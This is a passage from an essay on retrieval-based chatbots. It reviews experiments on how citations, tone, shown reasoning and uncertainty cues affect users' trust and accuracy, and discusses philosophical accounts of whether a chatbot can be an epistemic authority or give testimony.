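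**Appeals** vary in value depending on who hears them. NewsGuard considers publishers' objections but makes the final decision itself, and the Consortium News ruling suggests that a court will not overrule an opinion about reliability. Wikipedia's public discussions are more open but take a lot of volunteers' time. Few chatbots offer publishers even an explanation. A public service could cheaply publish its list, give a reason for each exclusion and have someone outside the service hear complaints.

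Independent raters reduce the temptation to approve sources that suit the institution running the chatbot. They must be independent in funding and methods as well as ownership. If two raters start from the same database, the second adds almost no evidence, as Goldman's formula shows. A rater independent of the chatbot can still have political leanings, so the service should check its ratings against a sample of claims whose truth is now known.

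**User-set limits** let people decide which domains a chatbot may search. Einarsson and colleagues mention this as a lighter alternative to having the provider judge sources. OpenAI and Anthropic already give developers such filters. They suit a doctor who wants answers only from medical journals, but work less well for people who don't know the subject. The Pew Research Center reports that only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true. Partisans could also exclude every outlet that might correct them.

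A public service could reduce that last problem by starting with a published default list, letting users add or remove sources, and noting in the answer when their changes have excluded something relevant. A voter who had removed the public broadcaster would then see that it had reported on the question, and could decide whether to read the report.

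## Do citations make people trust a chatbot more than they should?

Readers see a chatbot's choice of sources mainly as a few links beside an answer. Experiments on these links measure trust (how believable people say an answer is), reliance (whether they adopt it) and accuracy (whether the answer they settle on is correct). Suppose a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline and cites the electoral office. The link may raise the voter's trust in the wrong date. But if the voter opens it and finds the right date, reliance on the chatbot falls and accuracy rises. Citations cause too much trust when they make wrong answers more convincing without helping people tell wrong answers from right ones.

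### Small gains in trust, even from bad links

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a spring 2024 experiment in which 4,927 US adults saw answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. The text came from Google's AI search feature and was the same for every group. One group saw it as an AI answer without links, another as an AI answer with clickable links, and a third in the layout of an ordinary Google result, with a statement that AI had not produced it. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, completeness, trustworthiness and freedom from bias, and the average was their trust score.

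Links raised trust by 0.091 points. This is what would happen if one person in eleven scored every answer a whole point higher.

The ordinary layout scored only 0.043 points above the AI answer without links, which is weak evidence that people trust the same text less when they think AI wrote it. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the groups, about 27% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large. The AI label more clearly reduced people's willingness to share the answer with a friend, by 0.141 points.

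For seven of the nine searches, Li and Aral also made a version with one bad link, which was broken in five searches and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Trust was 0.021 points lower with the bad link, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid. However, they replaced only one link in each answer, so the result shows that people overlook a single bad link but leaves open whether an entirely invented list of references would work as well as a real one.

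Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed participants a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or completely random. Citations raised trust even when they were random.

People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, as Ding and colleagues had predicted from the theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. When people had checked random citations, their trust in the answers did not differ significantly from trust in answers without citations (p = 0.38). The trust gained from a random citation may therefore disappear once somebody opens it. But participants decided for themselves whether to check, so some may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

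Both experiments measured trust, and neither measured whether people ended up believing something false.

### Sources that contradict a wrong answer

To measure reliance, researchers need questions with known answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered every question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

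The table shows how often participants gave the same final answer as Theta. The last column is agreement with right answers minus agreement with wrong ones, so a higher number means participants were better at telling them apart.

| Theta's response | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
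| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first row is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which made Theta's wrong answers seem more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made participants agree more with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

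When Kim and colleagues asked participants for their opinions, however, the results were similar to those of the experiments on trust. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. Their confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.9 to 5.4, although more than two thirds of them still agreed with Theta. Sources can therefore make a wrong answer look better to most people while helping a minority to reject it, and a study that measured only trust would miss the effect on that minority.

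The sources were all real and relevant, and generally accurate, so a participant who opened one had a fair chance of finding the right answer when Theta was wrong. The random citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment offered no such chance. Kim and colleagues warn that junk or broken links would presumably not help, and might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Theta was also wrong far more often than a current chatbot would be on most questions. If the percentages in the table held for a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, adding sources to an explained answer would raise users' accuracy only from about 72% to 74%. Giving sources without an explanation would lower it to about 69%, because people would reject more right answers. The real figures would differ, since people would probably agree more often with a chatbot they had seen get nine out of ten answers right.

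### Source labels that nobody could open

A larger experiment tested sources only as a visual signal. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine to each of 5,151 US adults who regularly used AI. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong gardening answer recommended watering a snake plant every day.

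The answer appeared alone or with one of five indicators. Three showed the chatbot's confidence, as a label, a speech bubble or a percentage. The other two showed source icons, one of them with a sentence about how much the sources agreed.

Source icons alone had little effect. Trust was significantly higher with icons than with a confidence percentage, but by only 0.16 standard deviations, and it did not differ significantly between icons and no indicator. The difference may be due more to the percentage than to the icons, because some participants in the percentage group saw a figure of 30%, which could have lowered their trust, whereas the icons had no such negative version. Average perceived accuracy was highest with icons alone, but no difference between indicators was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

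Participants rated whether they had enough information to judge the answer. Icons with a sentence about agreement scored highest, at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the confidence bubble. But participants could not open the sources, so this indicator gave them no way to check anything. They also saw it with wrong answers, including a medical one that gave five times the usual starting dose of a blood pressure drug.

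Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the indicators no longer had a significant effect on trust. Participants now trusted right answers 1.9 standard deviations more than wrong ones, up from 0.08 before they were told.

The disappearance of the indicators' effects is not reassuring, because outside an experiment nobody normally tells users a minute later that the chatbot was wrong. It matters more that people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones beforehand. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, though the findings are unfavourable to such products. The experiment measured impressions of one screenshot, and participants had no decision to make that might have given them a reason to look more closely.

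### How often people open a source

Sources help people reject wrong answers mainly when people read them, and few do. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them. Participants opened a source in 26% of these tasks. The rate was 64% in a preliminary study in which 16 people described what they were doing as they worked, perhaps partly because someone was listening.

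In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the chatbots' answers. Even with that instruction, the highest rates of hovering over and clicking on references were about 22% and 12%, both for ChatGPT. With only 12 students, the differences between chatbots are uncertain.

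The share of people who open a cited source may be much lower still in ordinary use. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of under 1% for Google's AI summaries.

People describe themselves as more careful. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users. About 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did.

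People do some of this checking without using the cited links. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Of the 199, 82 consulted a web page other than an AI tool on every question, and 63 never did. Links supplied by the chatbot made up about 1% of these visits, so a study that counted only clicks on citations would have missed nearly all the checking.

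Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the question. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sites, and their trust made their answers more accurate when the chatbot was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Visits to ordinary web pages did not predict better answers overall, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results were often misleading. The experiment provided a web search button and paid a small bonus for correct answers, so it probably encouraged more checking than people do at home.

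It can be sensible not to open a link, since nobody needs to verify every recipe. But a citation may reassure everyone who sees it, while only the few who open it can use it to correct a mistake.

People often still answer wrongly after opening a chatbot's sources. When the chatbot Theta was wrong, participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who left their sources closed and just under 20% when there were no sources. The participants who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with.

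The biology tutor MuDoC makes checking easier by linking each claim to the exact source passage. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues wanted chatbots to go further and show an excerpt from the source with the answer.

### Factual and subjective questions

Readers may care less about sources when a question has no single right answer. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) reports this difference based on participants' written comments, not a measured effect. One participant wrote that subjective questions do not need sources. Others said sources decided their choice when an answer contained figures.

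The experiment compared pairs of answers to the same question, one based on good, relevant passages and the other on weaker material or the model's training alone. Workers on a crowdsourcing site said which answer they trusted more. They then saw the same pair again with information about its quality, such as a list of supporting passages for one answer and a warning that the other had no traceable origin. They chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing this information and in 165 afterwards.

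This improvement is large, but the warnings came close to telling people which answer to choose. Few chatbots warn users so bluntly that an answer has no source. The study also had only 21 participants, six of whom supplied 60% of the judgments.

Many participants preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. This is a problem for a chatbot that answers from vetted documents, since users may prefer a confident, unsourced list of tips to its careful answers.

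In Li and Aral's larger experiment, links significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, jobs lost to AI, and civilian oversight of the police. They had no significant effect on trust in answers about disputed subjects such as gun control and immigration, or about adult vaccine schedules, the most factual of the nine questions. The results therefore don't split neatly between facts and opinions, and with only nine questions, the pattern may be noise.

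### A warm tone

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a friendly manner makes people more likely to agree. Half their participants used a neutral chatbot, and the other half used one that gave the same answers with emojis and emotional language, and opened with "Amazing question!" Both versions included working links.

The warm version roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). For someone who otherwise had a 50% chance of agreeing, this would raise the chance to about 67%. The estimated effect was nearly as large for right answers, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). A warm tone therefore probably makes people more likely to agree in general, rather than with wrong answers in particular.

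Accuracy did not fall significantly when the warm chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so people who would have chosen a different wrong answer on their own may have switched to the chatbot's, which increases reliance without changing accuracy. On a yes/no question, every extra agreement with a wrong answer would also be an extra mistake.

A chatbot's tone is much easier to change than its sources. A public service could spend months vetting documents and then undo some of the benefit by giving its chatbot a cheerful personality, which would make users more likely to accept the remaining errors.

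### Visible reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before their final answer, and some chatbots display these steps or a summary of them. Lack and colleagues argue that this display can encourage people to let the chatbot judge for them. Text such as "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering" reads like a person thinking, which makes it natural to treat the chatbot as something that could judge a question. But people don't defer to everyone who can think. Lack and colleagues say that people must also believe the system knows more than they do, and that marketing AI as superhuman encourages this belief.

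They add that the displayed steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons for their answers.

This argument is theoretical. The closest measured evidence is about ordinary explanations, which increased agreement with Theta's wrong answers from 78% to 83% when there were no sources. But explanations can expose mistakes. Three of Theta's twelve explained wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the inconsistent answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. The inconsistencies arose by accident on particular questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap.

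Hiding all reasoning would remove such clues along with the false reassurance. Checking the reasons for contradictions before showing them might keep more of the benefit, though Kim and colleagues suggest this without having tested it.

### Expressions of uncertainty

Signs of doubt lower trust more than links raise it. In Li and Aral's experiment, some answers had orange highlighting on claims that conflicted with other evidence online, and some also had green highlighting on well-supported claims. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average. Trust was 0.338 points lower for answers with only orange highlighting than for answers with both colours.

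Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether it signals high or low confidence, but their averages suggest that almost the whole drop came from the orange-only version, and that answers with both colours scored about the same as answers without highlighting. This assumes that participants saw roughly equal numbers of each version. No group saw green alone, so the experiment cannot show how a purely positive signal affects trust.

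Designers may want people to trust doubtful claims less, but people may then also reject correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

Warren and colleagues describe earlier work in which Kim and others tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" in a chatbot's answers. The phrases affected both trust and reliance, and the results depended heavily on their exact wording.

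Showing a confidence percentage does not solve this problem, because people interpret it differently. Of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took it as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that matched its source, and one thought a high percentage meant the chatbot had already checked the answer for her. Someone who believes this would probably check less.

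In the screenshot experiment, participants rated answers with a high-confidence signal as slightly more accurate than answers with a low-confidence signal (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5), and the difference did not depend on whether the answer was right. A confidence signal therefore helps only if it is usually correct.

A service with vetted documents could describe what it found instead of giving percentages. For example, it could say that its documents include the deadline for general elections but not for local ones. The user would then know to check the local deadline elsewhere.

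### Working links and reliable publishers

The experiments on sources varied quite different things.

| Experiment | What differed about the sources | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | Links or none; one broken or irrelevant link | Trust, willingness to share |
| Ding and colleagues | Zero, one or five citations; relevant or random | Trust, checking |
| Kim and colleagues | Good sources or none | Reliance, accuracy, confidence |
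| Warren and colleagues | Source icons or none | Trust, perceived accuracy |
| Łajewska and Balog | Supporting passages or a warning that there were none | Which answer people trusted more |

The experiments by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues varied citation quality only by whether a link worked or suited the subject. Łajewska and Balog varied the quality of the whole answer along with its support. None of these experiments compared a reliable publisher with an unreliable one while keeping the answer the same, which is the comparison a designer needs when deciding whether to replace blogs with official pages.

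Ouyang and Narechania's study comes closest to answering this question, because its nine chatbots cited references of different quality. Students' satisfaction remained high even with chatbots whose references scored poorly for accuracy. But the chatbots also differed in their answers and layout, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the references.

Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same answer about a registration deadline and citing either the electoral office or a gossip blog. Half the answers would be wrong, and the researchers would record whether people opened the link and which date they finally chose. To separate the effect of the publisher's name from the effect of the page's content, both pages would give the correct date in some trials and repeat the chatbot's answer in others.

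If people agreed with the chatbot equally often whichever publisher it cited, better sources would help them mainly by making its answers more accurate. Users would not become more cautious when the sources were poor, so the designer would have to keep bad sources out or add a visible warning. If people trusted the electoral office more, seeing its name would make them more likely to accept correct answers, but also more likely to accept a date the chatbot had misread from the office's page, unless they opened the link.

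## Can a chatbot be an epistemic authority?

A respected publisher's name may lead people to accept a chatbot's answer, but that doesn't settle whether they should. Philosophers have debated how much weight to give the word of a doctor, a teacher or anyone else who knows more than we do. Some now ask whether a chatbot can have the same standing.

### What makes someone an authority

On Jäger's fullest definition, someone is an epistemic authority for you if you correctly believe that they are able and prepared to help you reach an epistemic goal, and they can do so because they are much better placed than you. This status is relative to a person, subject and time, as well as to the epistemic good you are seeking, such as knowledge or understanding.

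Each part of the definition excludes someone a pupil might turn to when learning about cell division. The pupil's belief has to be correct, which excludes a charlatan with a convincing manner. A professor who knows the subject but can't explain it to a 14-year-old isn't able to help, and one who never answers questions isn't prepared to. A parent who helps by switching off the television isn't drawing on knowledge of biology. A classmate who is right 80% of the time isn't far enough ahead of a pupil who is right 78% of the time, to use Jäger's figures.

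An epistemic authority can also lose that status. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski imagines a sensible doctor who one day tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, and you should then stop treating her as your medical authority. A chatbot could lose its authority less dramatically, when its documents go out of date or the company changes the model.

Unlike expertise, authority is relative to a person. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people, and a substantial number of true beliefs overall. In an example Jäger takes from the philosopher Michel Croce, a grandmother who explains to her grandchild how fish breathe may fall well short of this definition and still be the child's authority. Conversely, an expert who can't or won't help you is not an authority for you. A biology chatbot could therefore be an authority for a pupil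 without matching biologists, and without being an authority for the teacher.

### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski argues that once you have found an authority, the authority's belief should replace your other reasons rather than being added to them. She calls this preemption. You don't have to forget your reasons, but your belief should no longer rest on them.

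The main argument for preemption is about track records, and Zagzebski adapts it from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. It can be set out in steps:

1. On questions of this kind, the authority is right more often than you are.
2. If you always adopt its answer, you will be right as often as it is.
3. If you sometimes overrule it, you will be right less often, because you will lose more right answers than you gain.
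4. You want to be right as often as possible.
5. So you should let its verdict replace your own reasons.

Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70% correctly, and your mistakes are independent of the authority's. Out of 100 questions, the results would be as follows.

| | You are right | You are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authority is right | 63 | 27 |
| Authority is wrong | 7 | 3 |

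You disagree on 34 questions, and the authority is right on 27 of them, or 79%. If you follow it every time, you get 90 questions right. If you toss a coin whenever you disagree, you get only 80. So you should side with the authority, which is the argument's conclusion.

But the conclusion goes further than the premises, which support adopting the authority's answer but don't show that your own view is worthless. You and the authority agree on 66 questions, and the shared answer is right on 63 of them, or 95%. Someone who preempts would be 90% confident in every answer, which is too confident after a disagreement and not confident enough after an agreement. On the total evidence view, you weigh the authority's verdict as a strong reason alongside your others, so you would be 79% confident in its answer when you disagree and 95% confident when you agree.

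The difference matters if you have time to check some of the answers. Checking the 34 on which you and the authority disagree would catch seven of its ten mistakes, while checking 34 at random would catch three or four. Someone who has set their own view aside doesn't know which answers to check.

The weighing is easier to follow in odds. An authority that is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1, and your 70% gives odds of about 2.3 to 1. When you agree, you multiply them to get 21 to 1, and when you disagree, you divide them to get about 3.9 to 1 in the authority's favour. You should keep your own view only if your evidence on the question is stronger than the authority's word. Suppose a chatbot with the same 90% record says you can still register to vote on 5 March. You open the electoral office's page, which gives 1 March as the closing date, and reading such a page gives you the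 right answer 99% of the time. Dividing 99 by 9 gives odds of 11 to 1 in favour of the page, so the chance that you have missed the deadline is about 92%.

In this case, overruling the authority makes you more accurate. The track-record argument applies only when you can't tell which disagreements you would be right about, and sometimes you can tell.

In reply, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption, discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson who looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. They accept that the layperson may weigh what she sees, but say that the question is then outside the astronomer's domain, because looking is at least as good as the astronomer's method. Jäger objects that the same would be true if she did see the comet. The astronomer would lose authority over the question by being proved right,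 which is absurd. Similarly, a chatbot would stop being an authority on the deadline as soon as a user opened the cited page, even if the page confirmed its answer.

Preemptionists also warn against double counting. If the authority has already considered your reasons, adding them to its verdict counts them twice. But you often can't know whether it has. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him 5,500 feet was enough, and got into his plane without explaining. Bocheński followed, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons and rejected them or had never thought of them.

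The worry about double counting does limit what we can conclude from the numbers. If you and the chatbot have both learned from the same encyclopedia, your mistakes will overlap. Suppose you are wrong about all ten questions the authority gets wrong, and about 20 others. You now agree on 80 questions, and the shared answer is right on 70 of them. The authority is right on all 20 questions where you disagree. Agreement therefore slightly lowers the chance that the authority is right, from 90% to 87.5%. To weigh the evidence properly, a user needs some idea of how far the mistakes overlap, which most users don't have. Preemption is cruder but needs no such estimate, so it is a reasonable rule of thumb for someone who knows almost nothing about the subject.

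Preemption is a poor rule for someone trying to learn. Jäger points out that good teachers want pupils to see where their reasoning is sound and where it goes wrong, not to drop their own reasons and adopt the teacher's view. He describes a "Socratic authority", who may not know the answer but can help people reorganise their reasons. England's standards for AI tutors, which call for hints before solutions, suit this kind of authority better than preemption.

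### Does an authority need beliefs?

The usual argument against AI authorities is that an authority must know or understand the subject, knowing requires belief, and language models have no beliefs. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald responds by revising the definition of an authority. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, summarises his reasoning: people relate to chatbots much as novices relate to experts, so we must either deny chatbots the status of authority anyway, grant that they have mental states, or revise what we mean by an authority. On Hauswald's functional account, deferring to a chatbot means treating its output as a strong enough sign that something is true for you to believe it. This deference is justified if the output is reliably connected to the truth.

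This may include too much, because it would make authority nothing more than reliability. Bell (2026) objects in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that a tree's rings would then be epistemic authorities too, since they are a reliable sign of its age.

Jäger's definition could count a chatbot as an epistemic authority while excluding tree rings, because it requires an authority to be able and prepared to help you with your goals. Tree rings offer everyone the same information, whereas a chatbot can take a confused question, find what the person needs and word the answer for them. For a chatbot, "prepared" would have to mean either that it simply answers when asked, or that the institution behind it keeps it running to help people. The second reading fits Jäger's remark that theories and instruments are products of people's work, so the authority of persons is arguably more fundamental.

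Bell would rather not revise the concept. He proposes treating an AI system as if it were a human testifier, then asking whether the known differences affect the question at hand. For example, if you are choosing between two chatbots, you can compare their track records and biases, as Goldman advises for experts, and it makes no difference that neither chatbot has beliefs. This approach is practical, but it works only where people agree on which differences matter, which they don't always do.

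Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. Whether AI systems lack understanding depends on what understanding is. If it means grasping how the parts of a subject fit together, and someone shows this by explaining, applying and correcting ideas, researchers can test models for it, and the answer may change as models improve, but no test will settle the question if understanding requires something that performance can't reveal.

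Even if AI systems have no expertise, they could still have authority, as the grandmother's case shows. Majszak and Sartori (2026) make a similar point in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*. They say the comparison between AI and human experts is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

Ferrario and colleagues also propose that when a person successfully appropriates an AI system, the two can form a hybrid agent that is both an expert and an authority. A radiologist who knows when to doubt her scanning software might be part of such a hybrid. A citizen who types a question into a public chatbot at home usually isn't, because he lacks the knowledge to contribute his share of the expertise. The idea fits the institution better, because when the Icelandic reviewers edited some of Evrópuvefur's answers for publication, readers could have trusted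 the combination of reviewers, archive and model without trusting the model alone.

### Does an authority need to be responsible?

One of Mizrahi's two arguments against artificial authorities is that language models are "bullshit machines". Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is speech produced without concern for whether it is true, and Mizrahi argues that its producers don't deserve our epistemic respect.

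Hauswald replied in the journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is a good one, since a thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and we rely on it because somebody built it well and tested it. Indifference to the truth is a warning sign in people because it usually makes them less accurate, but we can measure a machine's accuracy directly. A chatbot that answers from vetted documents also gets some of its reliability from authors who cared whether they were right.

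Mizrahi's other argument is that nothing should count as an epistemic authority if it can neither take responsibility for what it produces nor be held accountable for it, and that language models can do neither. The claim about language models is hard to deny at present. A doctor who gives reckless advice can lose her licence, but nothing comparable can happen to a model.

It is less obvious that authority requires responsibility. Nobody can hold the dead author of a reference book to account, yet readers still learn from the book. Jäger's definition doesn't include responsibility. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, challenges a similar assumption in academic publishing. The Committee on Publication Ethics holds that an AI system can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper.

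Responsibility does have an epistemic use, though. People who will face consequences for their mistakes have a reason to avoid them, so accountability is evidence of care. Testing can provide some of that evidence for a chatbot, but only for the kinds of question the tests cover.

Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. If they are right, a chatbot has no epistemic standing by itself, but an institution can give it some by taking responsibility for its answers. A university could do this by publishing a chatbot's answers under its own name, correcting mistakes publicly and telling users who made the final decision. A disclaimer under the chat box saying that answers may be wrong and users should check them instead hands the responsibility back to the user.

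### When to withhold deference

Lange accepts that some AI systems can be authorities but argues that users should weigh their outputs rather than preempt. He thinks the standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI. A system that usually outperforms people can seem infallible, so users assume its output already accounts for whatever they know. Someone who grew up trusting bad human authorities may still notice a bias or a contradiction, but it is harder for people to question an automated system that also shapes what they read. And when a system gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who preempts sets aside her own reasons and has none to replace them.

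Lange exaggerates the lack of signs of failure in AI systems, at least for chatbots. For example, when the fictional chatbot Theta gave a self-contradictory explanation for a wrong answer, participants agreed with the answer less often. Users can also inspect the passages a chatbot used if it displays them.

His rule is to defer to a recognised AI authority unless one of four conditions holds. The examples here apply these conditions to chatbots in schools and public services.

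| Withhold or revisit deference if | Example |
|---|---|
| The question is outside the system's validated domain | A pupil asks a biology textbook's tutor about exam rules |
| Evidence suggests bias or recurring errors | Reviewers keep finding outdated articles behind the answers |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | An adviser at the tax office gives a different figure |
| You have independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider | You know that your case falls under an exception the chatbot never asked about |

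A closed collection makes the first condition easier to apply, because a service can tell users what the collection covers. The last condition is harder to apply, because users have to know that an exception exists before they can tell whether a chatbot's answer takes it into account. The people most likely to need the chatbot's help are the least likely to know this.

Lange calls this a total evidence view, but it is closer to preemption than the name suggests, because the user defers if none of the four conditions applies. In the earlier example, a person who is right 70% of the time disagrees with an authority that is right 90% of the time. A vague memory that points the other way probably doesn't meet any of the conditions, so under the rule she correctly accepts the authority's answer. But the rule doesn't account for the disagreement, which should lower her confidence in that answer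 from 90% to 79%. For an important decision, such as whether to miss work to renew a permit, that difference could be a good reason to make a phone call.

Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks on their reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the conditions applies. GOV.UK Chat comes closer than a general-purpose chatbot because it covers a limited subject and has published test results. On this view, it is reasonable for a user to distrust a system that hasn't met these requirements.

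### Judging an answer that nobody wrote

Even if some chatbots deserve deference, users need a way to tell which ones. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus describes five ways people decide whether to believe what they read online, and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them. He wrote in 2023 and 2024 about chatbots that did not consult sources, so some of his arguments are weaker for chatbots that do.

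One way to decide whether to trust a claim is to ask whether its source is an established authority. Magnus says a chatbot can't be one because it models only discourse, not the world that discourse is about. He also says a real citation requires looking something up in a database, which the chatbots he discusses did not do. Retrieval adds this step, so a reader can ask whether the cited publisher is an authority, although the chatbot might still misreport what the publisher wrote.

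Style is another common clue to expertise, because a person who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. A language model can produce the style without the knowledge, and giving it vetted sources doesn't make its style a reliable clue.

People also judge claims by their plausibility, which still works for rejecting nonsense. ChatGPT told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can see that this is wrong because two of the surnames don't match. But Magnus argues that plausibility gives little reason to accept an answer, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish between a guess and an assertion. A passage from a vetted document at least contains something that a person was prepared to assert.

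You can test a source on things you already know. If an ordinary source passes, it probably knows things you don't, since it would be a coincidence if its knowledge ran out exactly where yours does. This inference is less safe with a chatbot. ChatGPT gave Magnus a good account of inductive risk, a widely discussed topic, and then terrible answers about a closely related thesis. The test should be more informative for a chatbot with a closed collection, as long as the collection also covers the next question.

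The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus doubts that asking several chatbots helps much, and he asks why you need a chatbot if you are going to consult traditional sources as well. One answer is that the chatbot can find those sources. This is useful, but like a librarian's help, it requires less authority than answering the question.

### Relaying a source or speaking for itself

A librarian who hands you a book doesn't vouch for every sentence in it. Does a chatbot that answers from vetted documents just pass on what their authors say, or does it give testimony of its own?

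On most philosophical accounts, machines can't testify. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) argues that these accounts assume a testifier intends to tell you something, can be assessed by others as a rational and responsible agent, and can betray your trust. Freiman accepts that chatbots meet none of these requirements. But people do form beliefs from what chatbots tell them, so he proposes a separate concept, AI-testimony. An output counts if it states or implies a proposition, if an AI system generates and delivers it with no human other than the user directly involved, and if the user experiences it much as they would a person's testimony. Questions of trust and responsibility then concern the people and institutions behind the system.

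When Freiman's phone reads out a text message from his brother, he counts the testimony as his brother's, and the phone only transmits it. When a virtual assistant called Helen uses World Health Organization (WHO) data to report how many Covid-19 vaccine doses health services have given, he calls the report AI-testimony, because no human thought of that sentence or decided to send it.

Bell describes a case that the definition handles badly. A student has several language models write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands one in as her own. Her professor sees that a machine wrote it, but still learns something about Soviet media. The content came from a model, but the essay may not count as AI-testimony because the student chose it. Evrópuvefur's edited answers raise the same difficulty.

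The Helen case raises a different doubt. Freiman's test depends on who composed the sentence, but an interpreter also composes every sentence, and listeners still attribute the content to the speaker. A better test is whether the source would accept the answer as something it had said. The WHO could hardly reject a sentence that correctly reports its own figure, so Helen seems to be relaying the WHO's testimony in new words.

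Applied to a chatbot that answers from an electoral office's pages, this test gives different results for different kinds of answer.

| What the chatbot does | Example | Whose claim is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes | Shows the office's sentence giving 1 March as the deadline | The office's |
| Condenses | Gives the date but omits that it applies only to local elections | The office never made the claim without that limit |
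| Combines | Joins the deadline with another page's rule about people who have moved, and tells a user she has until 8 March | The chatbot's, because no page says this |
| Adds from training | Says that offices usually accept forms a few days late | The chatbot's, with no source behind it |

Even when a chatbot only quotes a source, it implies that the passage it selected answers the question. If a user asks about a national election and the chatbot quotes the deadline for local ones, the mistake is the chatbot's, even though every word comes from the office. The passages the chatbot selects can also make an answer one-sided, as in the example of the articles on fishing rights.

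A chatbot needs less authority to relay a source than to combine several. When it relays a source, it has to find the right passage and report it faithfully, but it can rely on the author's knowledge of the subject. Combining sources also requires it to know how they fit together, for instance whether the rule about people who have moved applies to this deadline. That is a judgment about electoral law, and the office's approval of each page doesn't cover it. If Sparrow et al. are right, somebody would also have to accept responsibility for the combined claim, since the people who wrote the separate pages have not.

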